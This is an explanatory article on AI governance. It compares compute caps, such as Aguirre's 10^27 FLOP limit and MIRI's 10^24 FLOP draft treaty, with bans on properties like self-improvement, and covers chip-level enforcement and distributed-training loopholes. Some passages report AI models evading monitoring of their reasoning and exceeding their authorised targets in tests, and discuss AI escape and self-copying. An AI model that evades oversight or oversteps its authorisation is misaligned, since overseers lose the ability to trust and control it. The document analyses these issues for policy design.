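# Compute caps compared with bans on specific AI properties such as self-improvement

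## What a compute cap restricts and what a ban on AI properties restricts

Proposals to stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it) usually limit compute or ban systems with a defined property. Several do both. Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system. The banned properties include the ability of a system to improve itself or to copy itself to other machines without permission. The choice between the two approaches determines what inspectors have to examine and when.

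People who want to stop AGI mostly fear losing control of it. Anthony Aguirre argues in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to its builders, and that nobody could control a superintelligence. He also argues for acting before such a system exists, because once a company has paid for one, the pressure to use it will be enormous, and somebody may leak or steal it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), however, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call AI that evades human control a "more speculative" concern than AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons.

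### Counting compute

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP measures an amount of computing by counting floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

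A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text in fragments called tokens, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out what this costs. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. That gives the standard estimate:

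training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. In the method notes on its *Estimation* page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts only the parameters in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give a figure more than thirty times too high.

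The same number can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run would take about 35 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each achieving 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. An inspector who distrusts a developer's account of its model can therefore check it against chip-hours, which cloud companies already record for billing.

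The estimate, though, leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which is small for short texts and grows with long ones. It also covers only the main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only that run, since later fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, counts almost everything that adds to a model's abilities, including the generation of private synthetic training data. It exempts failed experiments and the training of "parent" models whose abilities a developer then distils into a new one. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run comes to 3% less than the EU law's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model could fall on either side depending on what is counted.

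Running a trained model, called inference, takes only the first 2 operations per parameter per token. For the 100-billion-parameter model, a 10,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and six billion such answers would use as much compute as the training did. Large developers work at that kind of scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between inference and the combined total for research and training.

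Using more compute to run a model (inference) also makes it more capable. DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro reports results for the same trained model at three levels of reasoning effort. On a February 2026 mathematics contest, it scored 31.7 when it answered directly, 94.0 when it reasoned at length, and 95.2 at maximum effort. A limit on training compute alone would not distinguish between these three levels. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of compute thresholds, found no existing threshold that attaches a duty to inference.

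### Caps and thresholds

A compute cap is a limit that nobody may exceed. Anthony Aguirre has proposed caps on the compute used to train and run AI, and a draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. A compute threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP line, imposes duties on developers who cross it but does not prohibit crossing it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant them.

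The same compute threshold can be used to require notification or to cap training. Under current EU law, a company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the European Commission, whereas a cap at 10^25 FLOP would prohibit the run.

The difference between a cap and a threshold is easy to miss because most scholarly arguments for regulating compute are arguments for thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. Koessler and her co-authors go further and argue that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is too poor a measure of risk. A threshold can be crude because the examination that follows corrects its mistakes. A cap has no second stage to correct it when it blocks a harmless large model or allows a dangerous small one.

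### Compute as a proxy

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for danger, though both correlations are loose.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, as long as the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. Abilities improve less regularly, so nobody can tell from this curve where a given dangerous ability will appear. According to the law-journal article, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That may well be right,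 but it doesn't help much in choosing where to set a cap, since an attack on a computer network also either works or fails.

Small models can be dangerous too. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. This is a serious objection to compute rules in general, but a weaker one to a cap meant to stop AGI, because a narrow chemistry program is not a step toward AGI.

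Better methods are a bigger problem for such a cap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart to V4-Pro, activates 13 billion parameters per token, while the company's previous model, V3.2, activated 37 billion. Before any fine-tuning, Flash still scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. If such progress continues, a fixed number of FLOP will produce a more capable system each year.

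Compute is a loose measure, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to pause AI development, argues for basing a prohibition on it because capability tests miss failure modes nobody has thought of, whereas a regulator can count FLOP and step in early. It would still use the tests to recalibrate the compute limit over time. Aguirre argues that an enforceable prohibition needs crisp definitions and practical verification, and that compute offers both. He concedes that a cap is blunt and, unless it is quite low, probably would not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. Much of the disagreement is about whether it is worse to stop harmless models or to let a dangerous one through. Someone who believes that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be irreversible will accept a rule that also stops many harmless models, while someone who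 doubts this will want a threshold that triggers further review instead.

### Property bans and what they forbid

A property ban forbids AI systems that have a defined ability or trait, regardless of how much compute went into them. For example, the campaign group ControlAI has a phased plan to prohibit defined capabilities. Because such a ban targets the dangerous property directly, it covers a small model that can break out of its computing environment but not a huge, harmless one.

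AI properties are harder to define and measure than compute. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but at present they can reliably establish a model's abilities only once it exists. Test results also shift with small changes in wording. As the law-journal article points out, a test can show that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is far harder. People even dispute how to define some properties. Aguirre, for example, doubts that everyone will ever agree on whether AGI has arrived.

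The word "property" also covers several different things. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid, among other things, systems that can improve themselves autonomously, systems "designed to escape enclosure" and deliberately deceptive AI. The first is defined by what a system can do, the second by its makers' intent and the third by how it behaves. Lawmakers have to choose which of these to use, because each requires different evidence.

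| What the rule forbids | Example | Evidence | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a system can do | A model able to copy itself to a rented server | Capability tests | After training, or partway through |
| What a system does | A model that has copied itself to a rented server | Logs and incident reports | After the event |
| What developers do with it | A company that has its model design and train the next one | Work records, audits, staff testimony | While the work goes on |
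| What developers intend | A project whose aim is a self-improving system | Plans, budgets, internal messages | Possibly before any training |

A ban on abilities is the most protective of the four and the hardest to apply, since it covers even a model that has never misbehaved and perhaps never would. Behaviour is much easier to recognise than abilities, but if the forbidden act is escape, a rule that applies only once the act has occurred may come too late to help.

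Rules on what developers do are the most like ordinary company regulation, because inspectors can check records and question people. But it is hard to decide which practices to prohibit. When DeepSeek trained V4, for example, it had the model grade its own answers on tasks with no simple right answer, and trained the grading along with the answering, using only a small set of human judgements. It is unclear whether this counts as AI improving itself. A ban worded loosely enough to cover it would also cover a good deal of routine engineering, but a tighter one might miss the practices it was meant to stop.

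A rule based on intent allows the earliest intervention, but companies write their own plans and can learn to phrase them carefully. A system can also acquire a dangerous ability that nobody was aiming for, as the GPT-3 arithmetic results suggest, and a rule based only on intent would not cover that ability.

### Four questions for any limit

Four questions apply to every rule of either kind, whether it sits in a treaty, a statute or a company's test programme.

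1. Is it enforceable? A good answer names an authority that can stop the forbidden work before the harm occurs, and that has the power to make even a rich company or a rival state comply.
2. Is compliance verifiable? A good answer describes evidence that an outsider can check without relying on the developer's word.
3. What loopholes does it leave? In a good answer, the ways round the rule cost about as much as obeying it, or leave the evader with a much weaker system.
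4. Is it robust to algorithmic progress? A good answer explains how the rule will still stop the same dangerous systems when developers can build them with far less compute.

The third and fourth overlap, but Heim and Koessler distinguish them. A developer who hides part of a training run, or moves it abroad, is circumventing the rule. Better algorithms come from ordinary research and weaken a compute limit even if everyone obeys it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to police AI chips, calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. A regulator can respond by lowering the limit, but each reduction brings more chips and companies under the rule. A property ban sets no FLOP threshold, so its wording needs no such revision. It still becomes harder to enforce, because cheaper training increases the number of developers who could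 build the forbidden system and would need to be monitored.

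## Anthony Aguirre's proposed caps on training and running compute

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, he asks governments to impose two hard limits. The total compute used to produce any AI output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would also have to report every model above a hundredth of either limit.

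Aguirre separates the AI development that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from the development they can manage. Rules for managing AI can leave grey areas, but a prohibition has to hold between rival countries. A company that one country stops can move to another, and neither the US nor China will hold back without assurance that the other is doing the same. Two governments that distrust each other would have much less to argue about in a count of operations than in a definition of superintelligence.

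AI chips are also hard to make, which helps with verification. Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them, so he expects verification to need the cooperation of only a handful of large firms.

### Why there is a speed limit

A training cap limits how capable a single neural network becomes, but not what people do with it afterwards. Aguirre (2023) worried about this in an earlier essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works dramatically faster than they do. He also warned that enough well-made networks, correctly connected, might together form a superhuman system even if each stayed under the training cap.

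The speed limit applies to the whole connected system. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define the speed as the compute that goes into the next output, divided by the time since the last one. The compute used by a thousand copies of a model that pass messages to each other is therefore added together, while two customers' separate conversations with a chatbot are counted separately because neither affects the other.

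At full use, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, would reach the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 40% of peak speed, which is more typical of real training, it takes about 290 days.

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Chips work faster when they handle numbers less precisely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 chips would reach the limit at that precision. In his 2023 essay, Aguirre suggests standardising on 16-bit operations and agreeing conversion factors for other precisions. A treaty would have to settle this, or the same data centre could count as either at the limit or at twice the limit.

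A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is almost certainly too high for people to keep up with the AI it allows. The 2023 essay estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to process text at human speed, so the cap allows at least 10,000 times that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, needs about 10^11 FLOP per token. At the cap it could produce a billion tokens per second, equivalent to 140 million copies each working at about seven tokens per second, Aguirre's figure for the pace of human thought. Real systems fall well short of their chips' peak speed, but even a tenth as many copies would be far more than people could supervise.

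The 2023 essay left both limits as variables, but its examples used 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s. A limit of 10^16 FLOP/s would have kept a large model to roughly human speed. The 2025 limit is 10,000 times higher and would let a single system use all of a very large data centre. Epoch AI dates the first site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to September 2024. By February 2025, the month before Aguirre published, the largest site had the equivalent of 200,000, about twice what the cap allows, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The cap would stop a developer from devoting the whole of one of the largest sites to one connected system, but that is a much weaker restriction than keeping people in the loop.

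### What counts towards 10^27

Aguirre counts more compute than most regulators do. His total for a model includes every computation that could have changed its output, a set he calls the compute causal graph. This covers data preparation and fine-tuning. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, that model's training counts too, and so on through earlier models, back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Unlike the EU, Aguirre also counts the compute used to train the original model when a smaller one is distilled from it. Otherwise, a company could train a huge model once and then make small, strong models from it that each appear to have used little compute.

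Read literally, the definition also counts the compute of a model that writes its successor's training code, because that model has affected the successor's output. Failed trial models are excluded only if a human decided to discard them. A company that let its AI systems run their own research would therefore use up more of its allowance with each generation, which is about as close as a compute cap can come to banning self-improvement.

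But the full count, though much harder to get round than a simple count of chip-hours, lacks much of the crispness Aguirre wanted. An inspector can check chip-hours against billing records. To check a causal graph, the inspector needs the history of every dataset and has to judge whether a human's changes to it were "significant". That history often can't be traced, because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models that nobody can identify.

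### Gate closure step by step

Aguirre calls his plan "gate closure", and the *Appendixes* give an example of how it could proceed.

1. **The pause.** Citing national security, the US executive branch asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies based in the US, doing business there or using chips made there. The US urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.
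2. **Oversight and licensing.** Within about a year, the US requires companies to register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers have to build controls into their hardware and its software. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing. The totals go to a US agency.
3. **The international agreement.** The US, China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members hold their chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. Countries that stay out face export controls on high-end hardware, and those that join can get technical help.
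4. **International enforcement.** The chips report directly to the agency as well as to the governor. The agency agrees compute limits with the member states, which give them legal force at home. It can later lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

The order of the steps matters because the first is a request. In the 2023 version of the plan, Aguirre acknowledged that even after the second step the US would have "requested but not imposed" any limit. He expected most companies to comply anyway, while complaining. He may be right about a pause of some months, when every rival has received the same request from the same government, but this seems optimistic for the years that a treaty with China might take. The pause also lasts only as long as other countries go along with it.

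Executive action is also easy to undo. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since rescinded it. In the main text of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks governments to impose the caps as hard limits from the start, which would need a stronger legal basis than his example provides.

### Enforcing the caps on the chip

The technical part of the plan relies on a secret key inside each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and nobody can read the key out. A governor can identify the chip from its signature and send back permissions that only that chip will accept. By default, the governor is the company that sold the chip. Several parties could share the role, so that a permission needs, for example, signatures from three out of five of them. In a treaty between rivals, this would keep any one government from switching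 off everyone else's computers.

With metered use, the governor licenses a chip to perform a fixed amount of computation, and the chip then stops until it receives a new licence. A licence for 10^20 FLOP would last an H100 about 28 hours at full speed. The governor could halt a training run or shut down a deployed model simply by not renewing the chips' licences.

A second control allows each chip to connect only to other chips on an approved list. Training a large model requires very fast links between chips, so the list caps the size of a cluster's training runs. A closed group of 1,000 H100s would need more than 30 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. The list can also enforce the speed limit, because a running system can be no faster than the combined speed of the chips it can reach.

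Attested training is the most ambitious of these controls. The chips would produce cryptographic proof that a model was trained with specific code, specific data and a stated amount of compute. An outsider could then verify that amount without seeing the model or the data, which companies and governments both want to keep secret.

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of this system, and he points to related products. Phones and some laptops block unapproved operating systems. Apple can lock a stolen device remotely and later reactivate it. IBM and Intel sell data-centre processors with capabilities that the manufacturer can unlock remotely. Remote permission therefore works at commercial scale, but none of these products counts the FLOP in a training run, limits which AI chips can form a cluster or proves what data a model was trained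 on. The *Appendixes* say that software and firmware updates could cover many of the requirements for now, but that a robust system would need changes to later generations of hardware.

There are two reasons to doubt that the updates would hold for long. First, the controls would have to withstand a government that owns the chips, employs skilled engineers and has time to take the hardware apart, whereas a phone lock only has to stop a thief. Second, there are a great many older chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s operating at the end of 2025. If 0.6% of that computing power escaped the scheme and ended up in one place, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about ten months.

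Aguirre's plan depends on metering compute, because reports from companies would be a weak substitute. In the plan's first phase, companies would report good-faith estimates of their compute every quarter, but a company could finish a forbidden run well before its next report was due. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Lee expects another Microsoft site to manage 225 such GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about a week.

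### Which models have reached the cap

When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, he noted that it was more than any existing model had used. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, supports this. Its largest entry is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

By late 2026 at least one model had nearly reached the cap. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (Info Data, 2026), drawing on a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 FLOP, over 50 million times GPT-1's. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the same graphic, gives GPT-1's total as 18 quintillion operations, which implies about 9 × 10^26 for Astra.

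Without compulsory reporting, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra would have been legal, because that estimate is too close to the cap. When Epoch AI has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates from known hardware should be more accurate, but an undercount of about 11% would put Astra over the cap. Astra would also exceed the cap if OpenAI used an earlier model of 10^26 FLOP to write training data and a regulator applied Aguirre's full tally.

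Another problem with the cap is that developers have been advancing the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute it allows. Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper and now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far less.

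On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous training runs may soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, was less alarmed, replying that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a larger model, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27. If his guesses are right, Aguirre's cap would still block the next increase in scale.

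The proposal offers no protection against what companies have already built, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. According to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's own safety framework. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown software flaws and devise new attacks on well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. In adversarial tests, it was also able to evade monitoring of its reasoning. However, OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target when tested on very hard or impossible tasks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards.

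Aguirre might answer that the cap was never meant to rule out a model like Astra. Astra seems to fit his definition of AGI, which is a system with strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. His plan would allow such a system below the cap if a national authority approved the developer's safety plan before training and the developer could demonstrate bounded risk before release. Strict liability for harm would also apply. The cap is a backstop against superintelligence, and whether 10^27 FLOP is low enough for that depends on how much more capability developers can get from the same compute. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 scored well above its best public model, and McCandlish's remark about compute covered only released models.

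Some people at the AI companies now favour measuring something closer to capability than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is the error a model makes in predicting text before any fine-tuning. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A better training method lowers the loss, so a limit on loss accounts for some of the progress that a FLOP count misses. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could make a model much more capable at that stage without changing its pretraining loss. The proposal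 is also voluntary, so for now it cannot replace a legally binding cap.

### Lowering the cap

Aguirre anticipated that a cap of 10^27 FLOP might become too high, and he would let the international agency lower it. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models had improved at that pace, a cap equivalent to his original one would have fallen to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. GPT-6 Astra would be well over that cap, and so would Grok-3, which was already on the market when he made the proposal.

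The table of safety tiers in the *Appendixes* prohibits training or deploying any model above the cap, with no exception for existing models. If the agency lowered the cap and applied it as written, companies would have to withdraw products that many businesses had come to rely on, and they would strongly oppose the change. If the agency exempted existing models, the systems that had prompted the change would stay in service, and their owners would be protected from new competitors.

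A company that complied would still have the trained model on its disks, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. In his 2023 essay, Aguirre estimated that running GPT-4 satisfactorily takes about 128 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is one twenty-fifth of the level at which a cluster would need a governor's regular permission, so a stolen or secretly retained copy could run without that permission. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it could not be withdrawn.

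Aguirre concedes most of this in a footnote, where he writes that a deployed system is "exceedingly difficult to roll back", especially once others can build its equal. He uses the point to argue for precaution, but it also counts against setting the cap at 10^27. A cap above every existing model is easy to propose because no company has to give anything up. But if the cap proves too loose, it will already have allowed models that nobody can recall, whereas an agency can raise an overly strict cap at any time. By his own reasoning, the first limit should have been considerably lower.

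## The draft treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP and restricts research

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a cap a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the treaty. It would also ban research into more efficient ways of training AI, because Scher and colleagues expect better methods to make a compute cap ineffective on its own.

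Article I of the treaty is a property ban. It forbids artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so if a developer breaks the compute limits without authorisation, the coalition will presume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove only how much compute the developer used.

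### Why the limits are so low

The authors settled for a compute limit only because nobody can test a model's abilities in advance, and they concede that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the methods of mid-2025, and they wanted some margin in case methods improved. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI assumed that a treaty would take one or two years to take effect, and admitted that any such limit is a gamble.

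Several models had already passed the 10^24 FLOP limit when the treaty was proposed. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released since, used nearly ten times the limit in its main training run. The paper proposing the treaty notes that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

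A 2023 treaty proposal had already set a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The same threshold was a looser limit by 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could match one that needed about nine times as much compute in 2023.

The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, on the grounds that there is no way to stop them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The treaty would instead limit any further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. The coalition would therefore avoid a fight over withdrawing products, which Aguirre's agency would face if it lowered his cap.

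For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to give the coalition's technical body all its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could demand copies of the partly trained model or order a pause. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more lenient and let the developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

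One reader of MIRI's post warned that politicians would find the cap extreme, since the EU only adds duties at ten times that level. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety and hoped the analysis would be useful to regulators. Another reader thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, no government could enforce a low enough cap, and a plan to prevent superintelligence would have to rely on something other than limiting compute.

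### Locating the chips

The treaty would require every country to register any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would start with compulsory declarations and check them against the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Intelligence agencies would use satellites to look for large sites, since a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Interviews with technicians, sting operations against smugglers and rewards for handing in chips would help find smaller sites.

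The authors expect to start with the largest sites and then move to smaller ones. Their estimates of training time assume that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| Computing power of the cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
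| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, but the paper's appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s. A hidden cluster of 99 H100s could finish a prohibited run in about four months, more than a year before the authorities expected to find it.

Smuggled chips are a bigger gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One percent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 12 days. MIRI concedes in its post that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

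### From registration to monitoring

Once authorities have found the chips, large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, as long as inspectors can install cameras and other equipment. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100s would have to move them into a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body certified that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is easier than finding old ones because few factories make them.

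Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing, because the treaty allows running models but prohibits training large ones. Training needs fast links between chips, so inspectors could require cables too slow for anything but running models. They could also measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. On-chip controls like those in Aguirre's plan would help later, but the authors expect secure versions to take two to five years. If inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, its owner must switch the chips off.

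Some of the necessary tools now exist as prototypes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six conference papers describes software that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. Another of the papers shows how to reproduce a model's output exactly, so auditors no longer have to accept an approximate match that could conceal other work. Barnett (2026), one of the treaty's authors, cautions in *The Closing Window* that such tools must get beyond demonstrations and withstand attacks by states.

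For sites that a country has not declared, the treaty provides challenge inspections. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the coalition's Executive Council must first agree by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. In the earlier draft, a majority of a 15-member council could order one. The current draft relies instead on each power's spies and satellites. A veto would itself look suspicious, but it would still keep inspectors out.

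Under the draft treaty, coalition members could impose sanctions on a country caught cheating and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. These threats are much easier to make against a small country than against either of the two that run the coalition. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its covered chips.

### Training across many small sites

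A developer could also stay below the registration limit at each site and connect the sites over the internet. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which runs across several clusters, from decentralised projects, in which a community contributes the hardware. They warn that both make training harder to detect and to shut down.

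The links between sites normally have to be fast because chips exchange corrections to the model after every training step. Newer methods let each site train on its own share of the data for many steps before it sends a compressed update to the others. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, combining such methods cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100. If the slow links did not reduce efficiency, ten unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days, using around $5 million of chips.

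The draft treaty already prohibits secretly spreading a large training run across many small sites, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed that countries also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. By MIRI's estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any one of those technicians could reveal the operation.

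MIRI wrote in April that the change "closes" the loophole, which seems too strong. Its later summary reports that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware at sites too small to trigger monitoring, and that this cost would not stop someone determined to build frontier AI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the source of that estimate, recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection as well as limits on hardware. A government could afford $4 billion. Keeping so many sites secret would probably be harder, but a developer who wanted to break only the 10^24 limit would need far fewer of them.

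### How fast training methods improve

All of these limits are based on the assumption that a dangerous model takes a lot of compute. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to train an equally capable model.

One method tracks how the least training compute used to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this with scores from a general index of AI ability. Few models are at each level, so a single unusual one can distort the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites one such calculation that gives an absurd 30,000-fold drop per year.

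The alternative is to fit an equation to compute, ability and release date for many models at once. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues did this with language models, using prediction error to measure ability, and found a threefold annual gain. Such fits often assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time, which is false and could bias the estimate in either direction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale, then compared models that share a training recipe to separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods.

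| Estimate | Annual reduction in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
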